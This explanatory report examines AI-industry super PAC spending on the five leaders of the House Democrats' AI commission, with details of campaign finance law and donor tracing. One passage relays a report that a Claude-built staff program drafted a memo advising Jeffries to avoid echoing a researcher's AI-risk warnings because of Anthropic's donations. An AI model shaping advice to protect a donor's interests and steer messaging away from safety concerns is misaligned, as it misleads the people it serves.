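# AI industry super PACs and the House Democrats writing their party's AI plan

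## The report, the commission and the campaign money rules

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy is a working group of Democrats in the US House of Representatives, set up to work out what the party should do about artificial intelligence. It has no power to pass laws. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, announced it on December 9, 2025, and named five members to run it.

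In the same election cycle, AI companies and their executives and investors put large sums into races for Congress. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the November 2026 midterms. The Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, regards the sum as a threat to democracy.

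In September 2026, reporter Luke Goldstein connected the commission to the money in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (2026). He wrote that the five members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Goldstein works for The Lever, an investigative newsroom, which reviewed the campaign finance records and published the article first. The news site Truthout republished it on September 17 under the headline above, labeled "News Analysis".

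### What The Lever reported

Goldstein started from Jeffries's interview on ABC's *This Week* on Sunday, September 13, at the end of a week in which fear of AI had become front-page political news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Saturday the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed that development should slow down, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026).

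Jeffries took the same position. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that he called for decisive action to slow the pace and said AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met that Tuesday. According to Goldstein, Jeffries' main example of what the party was already doing was the commission, which would evaluate the necessary steps and then "present an aggressive framework" so that Congress could act. ABC's written story does not mention the commission, but Goldstein linked to video of the broadcast for the quotation.

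Goldstein states that commission members received outsized support this election cycle and that the spending "seems intended to shape the party's policy response to AI", particularly if Democrats won a majority in November. The headline, which describes the donors' favorites as already writing the plan, also implies that the spending may succeed. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and the sums alone don't establish what the donors intended or whether they may succeed.

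Whether AI money is "outsized" depends on what it is compared with. By the end of June 2026, the two biggest AI political committees had put at least $44 million into 40 House and Senate candidates, a mean of $1.1 million each, according to a CNBC count in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), which appears on the website of Ted Lieu's office. In Texas, seven or more congressional candidates had drawn over $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs by spring, or at most about $400,000 each on average, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. If a commission member had received $500,000, that would be a little above the Texas average, well below the national one, and far above the amount for the typical House Democrat, who had received nothing from the two biggest groups by the end of June. The national mean is also an unreliable benchmark because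 a single expensive race can raise it. Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic spent more than $15 million on one Manhattan primary.

It is also unclear whose gifts should count as coming from AI "executives and investors". The Campaign Legal Center includes OpenAI and Anthropic in the AI industry, but also Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the data company Palantir and venture capital firms such as Sequoia. A tally that includes every Google employee will be much larger than one limited to AI laboratories, and it will be largest for members whose districts have many tech workers. Zoe Lofgren, one of the five, represents part of San Jose, where a donor with a technology job may just be a constituent. A fair test would compare each member with House Democrats of similar seniority from similar districts, and would apply one definition of "AI-linked" to everyone.

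Motive is harder to establish, although donors sometimes state theirs. When they don't, the pattern of spending can help, but a total for each member can't settle the question. Money that arrived before December 9, 2025 cannot have been a response to the commission. If donors gave about as much to similar Democrats outside the commission, they were probably supporting a type of candidate rather than seeking influence over the commission. When a super PAC spends on an incumbent who was going to win anyway, it is more likely to be seeking goodwill than trying to win the seat.

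The donors do not all want the same thing. Two rival super PAC networks have backed commission members. Leading the Future, whose main funders are OpenAI's president, his wife and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, favors light national rules. The Public First network, which has ties to a nonprofit that Anthropic funds, favors stronger ones. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes their rivalry as a proxy war, which is fair given how they have behaved toward each other. Truthout's headline puts a single "industry" behind the super PACs. That may be adequate for counting dollars but not for claims about policy, because a combined total doesn't show whether the money favors lighter or stronger rules.

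Evidence that the money works would be a commission member who changed position after the support arrived, or a commission proposal that a donor wanted and that the members' histories did not already predict. Those histories are an obstacle to the argument, because critics were complaining about the commission nine months before The Lever's article. On the day of the launch, Donald Shaw and David Moore of Sludge, an outlet that covers money in politics, wrote in *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) that the commission's leaders were among the House Democrats closest to the big technology firms. They cited stock holdings, past contributions and bills the members had signed onto. A month later the Revolving Door Project (2026), which monitors corporate influence on government, and eleven other groups wrote to Jeffries to object to the appointments for much the same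 reasons.

If these critics are right, the members leaned toward the industry before the 2026 primaries began, and the super PACs may have backed people who already agreed with them. The critics would answer that earlier contributions helped create that agreement. Still, agreement between a donor and a member in late 2026 is weak evidence that the donor's latest check caused it.

*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report about Caucus Pulse, a program that a Jeffries staffer built largely with Anthropic's Claude to follow lawmakers' posts and draft lines for Jeffries. After Coxon's resignation, the program produced a memo that advised hearings and oversight "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. The memo explicitly linked donations to messaging, but it was written by software, and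 Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. His call on ABC for slower development was closer to Coxon's warning than to the memo.

### The commission

Jeffries chose Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Lieu is also vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. Lofgren and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined them as ex officio co-chairs because they were the ranking Democrats on two House committees, Lofgren on Science, Space and Technology and Pallone on Energy and Commerce.

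The two ex officio posts complicate the money argument a little. Industries tend to give to senior members of the committees that regulate them, and did so long before anyone proposed an AI commission. The technology donors who supported Pallone might have given to whichever Democrat held his committee post.

Goldstein calls the commission a "five-person" body, and Lieu, in the launch statement, also referred to the five as its members. Jeffries announced a looser arrangement. According to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Zoe Lofgren's office, Democrats who had served on a bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress would hold key roles, and every House Democrat could take part. The five are best understood as the commission's leaders. Whether support for five people could steer the commission depends partly on how much the others have shaped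 its work.

Jeffries said the commission would meet throughout 2026 and build up policy expertise together with "the innovation community, relevant stakeholders and committees of jurisdiction". The innovation community, listed first, presumably means technology companies and their investors. Shaw and Moore noticed this wording and described the commission as a way for Democrats to deepen their engagement with the industry. Gottheimer put the purpose more strongly. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three tasks, the first of which is to help "craft the Democratic policy and legislative agenda on AI". The other two are to educate House Democrats about the technology and to hold regular briefings with people from industry, universities and civil society. Truthout's phrase "writing the party's AI plan" is therefore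 close to how one of the co-chairs described the job.

The plan was slow to appear. Jeffries was due to hold the commission's first meeting in the second week of January 2026, according to *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), an article on the website of Ted Lieu's office. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) still described the panel as looking at policies to take up if the party won the House. On August 10, less than three months before the election, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) carried the complaint that Democrats had yet to set out any vision for AI. So when The Lever published, the argument was more about who was writing the plan than about its contents.

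Goldstein's condition, a Democratic majority, has since been met. Mesa reported that Democrats won the midterms on November 3 and will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. By November 22, the interviewer in CBS News' *House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) was addressing Jeffries as Speaker-designate.

Even if Democrats win a majority, the commission can only recommend. A member has to introduce its ideas as a bill, the Speaker refers the bill to one or more committees, and both chambers have to pass it before it goes to the president, who can veto it. A party commission has its influence earlier, when it decides which ideas go into the party's bill. Pallone and Lofgren are also ranking members of House committees. When control of the House changes hands, the ranking member usually becomes the chair, who decides which bills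 the committee takes up. An AI company with an interest in federal law would have good reason to care about both of them even without the commission.

### Preemption

Most of this spending centers on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so when Congress legislates on a subject, it can also bar states from making their own rules. A federal law may set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. It may also leave certain subjects, such as child safety, to the states through exemptions that lawmakers call carve-outs.

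Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot sensibly build one product for fifty sets of rules. Michigan Public reported that an early super PAC ad against Alex Bores, a candidate in that expensive Manhattan primary, warned that laws like New York's RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork". Opponents reply that the states are the ones regulating. The Revolving Door Project argued in its letter to Jeffries that preemption could stop a state like California from developing a system suited to a new kind of threat, and would hand the matter to a White House that the group considers corrupted by the industry.

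A bill that preempts state AI laws could replace them with a strict national standard or with almost nothing. A lawmaker who says "I could support preemption" has therefore not yet said whether AI companies should face more rules or fewer, so the word is a poor test of whose side a commission member is on. Remarks by Pallone and Gottheimer sound different but are compatible. Pallone used the launch to reject "blanket moratoriums" on state rules, while Gottheimer said, in a Politico newsletter quoted by the Revolving Door Project, that House Democrats could accept preemption bills with suitable carve-outs.

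Republicans tried twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress, first in negotiations over that summer's tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and then in negotiations over the annual defense bill in the fall. They dropped it both times after objections from both parties, according to the New Jersey Globe. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz pushed for the defense bill version. Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were among its critics.

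President Donald Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to draft a recommendation for a national framework. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-chaired the earlier bipartisan task force with Lieu, said in January that the order asked Congress to help "on the preemption piece". The White House released its framework on March 20, 2026. According to Common Dreams, it calls for the federal government to preempt state AI laws. Republican House leaders promised the same day to act on it, in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026).

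They had not enacted it before they lost the election. From January, any preemption law will need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote. House Democrats were supposed to use the commission to work out their terms.

### How campaign money works

American law treats money given to a candidate differently from money spent on the candidate's behalf. It caps direct contributions, which go into the candidate's own campaign account. For the 2025–2026 cycle, one person may give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined, according to the law firm Covington (2025). An ordinary political action committee that supports several candidates may give $5,000 per election, according to Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025). Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates from their own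 funds. An executive who wants to get a lot of money to one campaign through direct contributions therefore has to bring in colleagues, relatives and friends, each with a separate limit.

Independent expenditures have no cap. They pay for things like television ads and mailers that urge people to vote for or against a particular candidate, and they are not arranged with any campaign. Two court decisions in 2010 made this unlimited spending possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not forbid corporations to make independent expenditures. The Court reasoned that spending a candidate does not control cannot serve as a bribe in the way that a gift can. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning to donors. It held that because independent spending does not corrupt, the government has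 no good reason to limit what people give to a group that only spends independently.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces these rules, settled the practical details in two advisory opinions that summer, and committees began to register with it as "independent expenditure-only" committees, commonly called super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. That is more than 140 times what he could give to any single candidate over the whole election cycle.

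All of this depends on the spending being independent. According to an archived FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, the spender may not act "in concert or cooperation with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate, a campaign or a party. If it does, the law treats the spending as coordinated, and FEC guidance says that limits then apply. Recent FEC decisions have weakened this separation. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticizes more than 30 of the agency's recent decisions, including one that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing and another that lets campaigns coordinate with them on text messages that ask for donations. Candidates can also learn what a super PAC has spent without talking to it, because the spending is public within days. Even if the law prevents a deal, a candidate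 can still feel grateful for the ads and make a sensible guess about what might bring them back next time.

The third vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Such a group may do some political work as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it generally does not have to name its donors. Axios reported that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, received $20 million from Anthropic. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the group does not disclose its donors and that the project had raised around $50 million, which left the source of perhaps $30 million unnamed at that point. The spokesperson added that the allied super PACs would name their contributors in FEC reports, as the law requires. But when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the contributor, and the nonprofit's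 own donors can remain undisclosed.

Transfers between committees make donors harder to trace, even when every step is public. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First PAC sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its affiliate for Democratic races. The affiliate's filing lists Public First PAC as the source, so a reader must also open Public First PAC's filing to learn that much of the money came from Anthropic executives and employees. The committees' names are little help. The Texas Tribune noted that they are generic and found the technology money behind them only in the filings.

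The FEC publishes spending sooner than it publishes donors. For most of the campaign, FEC rules require a committee that makes independent expenditures of $10,000 or more on an election to report them within 48 hours of the ad's release, and to report again for each further $10,000. In roughly the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to a companion FEC page. The committee lists the same spending again in its next regular report, so anyone who adds the quick reports to the regular ones without removing duplicates will count the money twice.

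Donors appear only in the regular reports, which super PACs file monthly or quarterly in an election year. Campaigns file quarterly and list the employer and occupation of each person who has given more than $200, so reporters can identify AI executives and investors. A review in mid-September 2026 could therefore include super PAC spending from a few days earlier, but for direct contributions to the five members it had to rely mostly on reports covering the period through June 30. A check that an AI investor wrote to one of their campaigns in August would not appear until mid-October.

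## What campaign finance records show for the five members

By December 2026, the filings covered far more of the campaign than Goldstein could have seen in September, and two free trackers had separated out the AI money. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, follows selected AI super PACs and donations by AI company employees in its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The newsletter Citation Needed counts more kinds of donor, including Google, Meta, venture capital firms and cryptocurrency companies.

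Goldstein wrote that the commission's members had received "a bonanza in campaign funding from Big Tech". That description fits Foushee, who got about $1.6 million of super PAC support in a primary she nearly lost. Both AI networks supported Gottheimer, though more than half of the money behind him came from the cryptocurrency industry. Lofgren received direct contributions of ordinary size from technology companies. No AI-linked support was found for Lieu or Pallone.

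### Valerie Foushee

Foushee represents North Carolina's 4th District, which includes Durham and is so Democratic that the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Her opponent in the March 3 primary was Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner who had lost to her in 2022. Allam entered the race in December 2025, the same month Jeffries put Foushee on the AI commission.

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's super PAC for Democratic races, spent nearly all of its money for Foushee within five days. Transformer lists $270,880 on February 19, $337,778 on February 20, and just over $1 million on February 23, eight days before the vote. The PAC's total for her as of December 1 was $1.62 million.

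Foushee's own campaign had raised just over $550,000 by February 11, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. One super PAC spent nearly three times that amount. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because her campaign kept raising money after February 11, the cutoff for the last regular report before the primary. But she would have needed another million dollars in three weeks to match the super PAC's spending. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, told NOTUS that outside support on this scale was "a huge help".

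Until then, outside groups had mostly favored Allam. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that American Priorities, a new PAC that aims to counter pro-Israel money in Democratic primaries, had spent $600,000 to support her, and that other progressive PACs had spent nearly $500,000. Rolling Sea Action Fund, an affiliate of the Congressional Black Caucus, spent $50,000 to support Foushee.

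Article One PAC spent much more for Foushee, $600,000. Sludge (2026) found that it had disclosed a single donor, an obscure nonprofit called the Guzman Foundation that gave a Virginia tax firm as its address. Sludge also found a link in FEC records to Robert Granieri, a co-founder of the trading firm Jane Street Capital and a major donor to the super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. The link was awkward for Foushee because she had sworn off AIPAC support the previous August. NOTUS describes Article One as unconnected to AI, so its money shouldn't be counted as AI spending.

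Altogether, these groups spent about $2.3 million for Foushee and $1.1 million for Allam. Dayen made his count before the primary, so Allam's final figure may be higher. Without Jobs and Democracy PAC, Foushee's outside support would have been $650,000, and Allam would have kept her lead in outside spending.

Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, or roughly one percentage point. Allam conceded the next day and said that the AI lobby had "just bought its first seat in Congress". Foushee already held the seat, so at most the money kept her in it. Allam would have won if about 600 of Foushee's voters had chosen her instead. The $1.6 million of late advertising could plausibly have moved that many people, but so could Article One's $600,000 or the ordinary advantages of incumbency, and the filings can't separate these effects.

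Andrabi (2026) wrote in *AI Is the New AIPAC* that none of the pro-Foushee ads mentioned AI and that they presented her as a fighter against Trump and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Andrabi is the communications director of Justice Democrats, which backed Allam against Foushee.

The anti-Trump message matches what Valerie Foushee's campaign had asked for. Campaigns often post a "red box" on their websites, a public note telling super PACs what they would like voters to hear. This is legal because reading a public web page does not count as coordination. Foushee's campaign wrote that primary voters needed "to see on TV" that she was a consistent progressive, and it listed her fight against the Trump administration first. The match is weak evidence that the PAC took its message from the page, since almost any Democrat in a 2026 primary would have campaigned against Trump. The same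 page attacked Allam over "more than a million dollars in dark money spending" and told readers that Foushee "can't be bought".

Allam made AI an issue, mainly through data centers, the computing facilities that AI companies depend on. A developer had proposed a massive one near Apex, in the district, and hundreds of residents were organizing against it. They signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose the project and refuse the industry's super PAC money. Allam campaigned against the project and supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed national moratorium on data centers. Foushee didn't support the project either, but said the decision belonged to local leaders. According to Andrabi, Foushee opposed a federal ban.

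This difference complicates the usual account of the race, in which the Public First network backed a Democrat who would regulate AI. Dayen noted that nobody knew which company would use the Apex site, so the site had no known connection to Anthropic. But a national moratorium would constrain every large AI developer, whatever its view of safety rules. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to prefer Foushee to Allam, whether or not that reason influenced the PAC. In her last ad, which focused on Iran, Allam criticized Foushee for being supported by a PAC associated with Anthropic, whose technology the US military had used in its attack on that country.

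Transformer lists five direct contributions to Foushee from three Anthropic employees, totaling $17,500, or about 1 percent of what the super PAC spent. The same list has $263,000 for Alex Bores, the New York candidate, and $202,199 for Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was running for the House. Neither was a member of Congress or the commission.

Foushee said before the primary that contributions do not influence her work in Congress. Afterward, she named regulating AI and overturning *Citizens United* among her priorities. Overturning that ruling could restrict the kind of spending that had helped her in the primary.

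### Josh Gottheimer

Dayen pointed out that the Public First network was also running ads about Gottheimer, so two of the commission's three appointed co-chairs were benefiting from ads that a leading AI company had partly paid for. He called this "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest".

Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, paid for the ads about Gottheimer, not Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to a February 23 New York Times passage reproduced by Currier (2026) in *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz*. The campaign cost $300,000 and was likely to run for several weeks in New Jersey. The ad showed AI-generated women and headlines, then asked residents to tell their representative to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams. It said Gottheimer "can make sure A.I. serves us, not the other way around".

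In April, a spokesperson for the nonprofit told ABC News that it had run ads thanking Gottheimer for his AI record, along with Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. But the ad that the Times described also pressured Gottheimer over a vote he had not yet cast, which makes it closer to lobbying than to campaign help. A group might buy such an ad because it was unsure how the member would vote.

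The ad's wording also affected disclosure. An ad that asks people to contact a congressman, without urging a vote for or against him, is not an independent expenditure, so the network's spending on Gottheimer does not appear in that category. FEC rules require reports on some broadcast ads that merely name a candidate, but only in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. New Jersey's primary was on June 2, more than three months after the ads began.

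Leading the Future, the rival network, endorsed Gottheimer that spring. On April 15, Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) called the endorsement recent and named four other House Democrats the network had endorsed: Yvette Clarke of New York, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Within about two months, both networks had publicly favored the same co-chair. Public First Action had asked Gottheimer to protect state AI laws. According to Common Dreams, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, was urging Congress to adopt the White House framework that would override them. Gottheimer was open to preemption with carve-outs, so each side could hope to get some of what it wanted.

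The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked the five Democrats in an April 15 letter to reject the endorsement. Thirteen other groups signed, including Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several children's online safety organizations. They objected mainly to the donors, writing that Leading the Future had taken over $50 million from Trump's allies at the top of OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. They also argued that preemption would strip away protections for children and consumers and put regulatory power in Trump's hands.

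The groups did not accuse any of the five of changing a position in return for support. They also did not mention Anthropic or the Public First network, although the network had just spent money on ads about Gottheimer.

None of the five appears to have replied publicly. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* described the letter and quoted a statement from Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who said they would keep supporting candidates based on their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI". Three weeks later they endorsed three more Democrats, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). All three had said AI needs regulation.

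The endorsement does not seem to have brought Gottheimer any super PAC money from the network. Transformer's New Jersey page lists AI super PAC spending only in Menendez's race, at $661,899. Menendez was not one of the commission's leaders. Citation Needed's later entry for Gottheimer's district, which covers the general election, also lists no spending by Leading the Future.

That entry does list $512,385 from Protect Progress, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. It also lists $105,100 in direct contributions from Andreessen Horowitz, the crypto exchange Coinbase, the venture firm 8VC and 12 other companies or their executives, an average of about $7,000 per company. Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, whose firm is 8VC, both back Leading the Future, so some of the people behind the endorsement probably also gave to Gottheimer directly. Their reasons are less clear, because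 Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in both AI and crypto, and Gottheimer sits on the House Financial Services Committee, which handles crypto legislation. A donor with crypto investments would have had reason to support him even without the AI commission.

### Ted Lieu, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone

Searches turned up no AI super PAC spending for Lieu, no endorsement from either network and no direct contributions from AI executives or investors. Jobs and Democracy PAC did not support him at any point in the cycle, and Transformer's list of AI super PAC spending between December 2025 and March 2026 does not include him. The tracker lists no contributions to him from Anthropic employees. Some people at other technology companies may well have given to him, since he is a senior California Democrat with a long interest in AI, but no total for such gifts has surfaced. Lieu is the highest-ranking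 of the three appointed co-chairs but has the emptiest record, which would be strange if AI donors were trying to win over the commission's leaders as a group.

Lofgren also had no super PAC support, and no endorsement could be found. Citation Needed lists $52,500 in direct contributions to her from Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and two other companies or their executives. That averages $10,500 per company, so a few corporate PACs giving close to the legal limit, perhaps with personal contributions from one or two executives, could account for the total.

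Lofgren received more in direct contributions from technology donors than several other Californians did. Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat from a nearby district, received $21,000, and Wiener received $24,600. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the earlier AI task force with Lieu, received $39,134. Lofgren's seat on the Science Committee and her Silicon Valley district could account for the difference, and she has raised large sums from internet companies throughout her career. Panetta and Obernolte had much more total support because Leading the Future's affiliates spent $599,280 on Panetta and $400,130 on Obernolte.

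The records show as little for Pallone as for Lieu. He is not among the candidates Jobs and Democracy PAC backed or the recipients of Anthropic employees' gifts, and Transformer's New Jersey page lists no AI super PAC spending in his race. No endorsement or total for direct gifts turned up. Pallone was in line to chair Energy and Commerce, so this counts against any simple theory that the money follows power over AI policy. But companies also have cheaper ways than television ads to reach a long-serving committee leader, including lobbying and ordinary PAC checks, and the absence of super PAC money doesn't rule those out.

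### Was the support "outsized"?

The result depends on which donors count as AI-linked. Each row of the table adds another kind of money. A dash means that no sum was found, though some money may have been given, especially in direct gifts from large technology companies.

| Kind of support, 2025–26 | Foushee | Gottheimer | Lieu | Lofgren | Pallone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures by AI super PACs | $1.62 million | – | – | – | – |
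| Direct gifts from Anthropic employees | $17,500 | – | – | – | – |
| Ads by Public First Action | – | $300,000 | – | – | – |
| Direct gifts from technology, venture and crypto companies or their executives | – | $105,100 | – | $52,500 | – |
| Independent expenditures by a crypto super PAC | – | $512,385 | – | – | – |

Foushee received all of the money if only AI super PACs and AI laboratory employees are counted, and about 85 percent if Public First Action's ads are included. On the widest definition, which includes all the crypto money, the five members received about $2.6 million, and Foushee's share was 63 percent. The median member, Lofgren, received $52,500, so the average of more than $500,000 per member can make support for the commission look broader than it was.

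The AI super PACs spent more for Foushee than for any other Democratic incumbent for whom figures are available, and they spent nothing for most House Democrats. Leading the Future had spent about $982,000 for Torres when Common Dreams reported on it before his primary. The comparable sums for Menendez and Panetta were about $660,000 and $600,000.

Foushee stands out less when compared with all Democratic candidates. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, two former members trying to return to the House from Illinois. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, more than nine times what it spent supporting Foushee.

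How large Foushee's $1.6 million looks also depends on the date of the count. In April 2026, when Transformer ranked North Carolina's 4th District third among all races by AI super PAC spending, that sum was about 45 percent of everything the Public First side had spent nationwide. By December it was under 9 percent of the spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC alone. A reporter looking in the spring would have had good reason to think the network cared a great deal about the commission. After the Manhattan primary, Foushee's race looked more like one of several the network had spent money on.

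How Gottheimer compares with the other members depends on whether crypto money is counted. Without it, he had about $405,000 in ads and direct gifts, which is a lot for a safe incumbent but less than Menendez or Panetta got from AI super PACs alone. Counting it raises his total to about $918,000, close to Torres's figure. But a consistent comparison would also add crypto money to the totals of Torres and every other Democrat, and the results may then be quite different.

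The endorsement is not much better as evidence of special treatment. By May, Leading the Future had endorsed at least eight sitting House Democrats, and seven of them were not among the commission's leaders. If the network had chosen eight of the roughly 215 House Democrats at random, the chance of including at least one of the five leaders would have been about one in six. The network obviously didn't choose at random, but a single endorsement is too little to show that the commission influenced its choices.

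The five differ even less from their colleagues in the direct gifts they received. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* counts more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients in the 2026 cycle, including candidates, party committees and super PACs. Leading the Future, Trump, the crypto super PAC Fairshake and Jobs and Democracy PAC account for about three quarters of it. The rest averages roughly $60,000 per recipient, but that average still includes other super PACs, so the typical candidate probably got much less. Lofgren's $52,500 may therefore be on the high side for a House member, though it is hard to call it a large sum.

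A fairer version of Goldstein's claim is that one of the commission's leaders received exceptional support from an AI super PAC and another attracted attention from both rival networks. This raises a question about a conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that AI donors singled out the five as a group. The empty records for two of the members make that less likely.

### What the filings leave out

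Public records don't show who originally gave much of the money behind Foushee's ads. Jobs and Democracy PAC raised $20.74 million by the end of September, about $15.4 million of it from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, according to Transformer, and in April it was the only disclosed donor. It is therefore reasonable to call the ads Anthropic-funded, but nobody outside the network can say how much of Foushee's $1.6 million came from the company.

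Axios reported that Public First PAC, whose donors are public, sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the first quarter. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $2.1 million on Foushee and Bores in the same period. At least $1.3 million of that must have come from elsewhere, and the nonprofit is by far the most likely source.

Voters in North Carolina also had to choose before the full list of donors was available. The PAC's spending on Foushee began after the February 11 cutoff for the last regular report before the primary, and its quarterly report came out in mid-April, six weeks after the vote. The delay mattered less than it might have because reporters had already connected the PAC to Anthropic and Allam had advertised the connection. Article One's donors were harder to identify in time. Sludge published its findings on that PAC five days before the primary.

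Records of direct contributions can also be incomplete or misleading. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker matches donors to AI companies by the employer named in each filing. Employers are sometimes wrong or out of date, and the smallest donors do not appear. One of the three Anthropic employees who gave to Foushee shares a name with a donor who gave $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC and whose employer is listed as Meta's Superintelligence Labs. If this is one person who changed jobs, a search by company would split the gifts between Anthropic and Meta.

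Employees' money can also reach members of Congress through a committee. Anthropic's staff had given $360,074 to one called Anthropac, more than they gave to any single candidate. If Anthropac gives some of that money to a member, the member's filing will list the committee as the donor, and a search for contributions from Anthropic employees won't include it.

The two trackers classify Jobs and Democracy PAC differently. Transformer labels it "pro-safety", while Citation Needed lists it among groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Both start from FEC data, which record the candidate, the amount and whether the spending is for or against the candidate, but not the reason for it. The labels are the trackers' own judgments about what the donors want.

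The filings provide little evidence of motive, as the Foushee case shows. Support for her came ten weeks after she was appointed to the commission, and she was the only sitting House member among the five Democrats Jobs and Democracy PAC backed. Both facts are consistent with Goldstein's suspicion. But she was also an incumbent in real danger of losing to an opponent who wanted a moratorium on data centers, and a super PAC with an interest in AI might have helped her for those reasons alone. No one has found any spending by the network on Lieu, who held the same post.

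The clearest sign of intent to shape policy is the Gottheimer ad, which the independent expenditure reports don't cover. In it, Public First Action told his constituents which bill it wanted him to vote against. The group wanted him to keep states free to regulate AI, the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted from him.

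## What the super PACs say they want and where they spent

Both networks say openly that they want to shape federal AI policy, so that part of Goldstein's claim about their intent is hardly in dispute. It is unclear whether they hoped to do so by winning over the commission's leaders. Their statements don't mention the commission, but their other spending gives some indication.

### Leading the Future

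Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that it had raised $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation. But Leading the Future told the FEC that it had received $50.3 million by the end of the year, so much of the $100 million had presumably been pledged but not yet paid.

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.1 million that the lead committee has raised. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so the filings don't quite support calling the committee OpenAI's super PAC.

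The lead committee funds two others, Think Big, which spends to support Democrats, and American Mission, which spends to support Republicans. The arrangement copies that of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns. In mid-October 2026 a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows that the committee spent $2.51 million, all of it to support one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

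In April the network's leaders told Axios that it had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed found $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings as of late November, and that figure may count some transfers twice. The difference of roughly $60 million could be gifts to Build American AI or pledges that had not yet been paid, but outsiders can't tell which.

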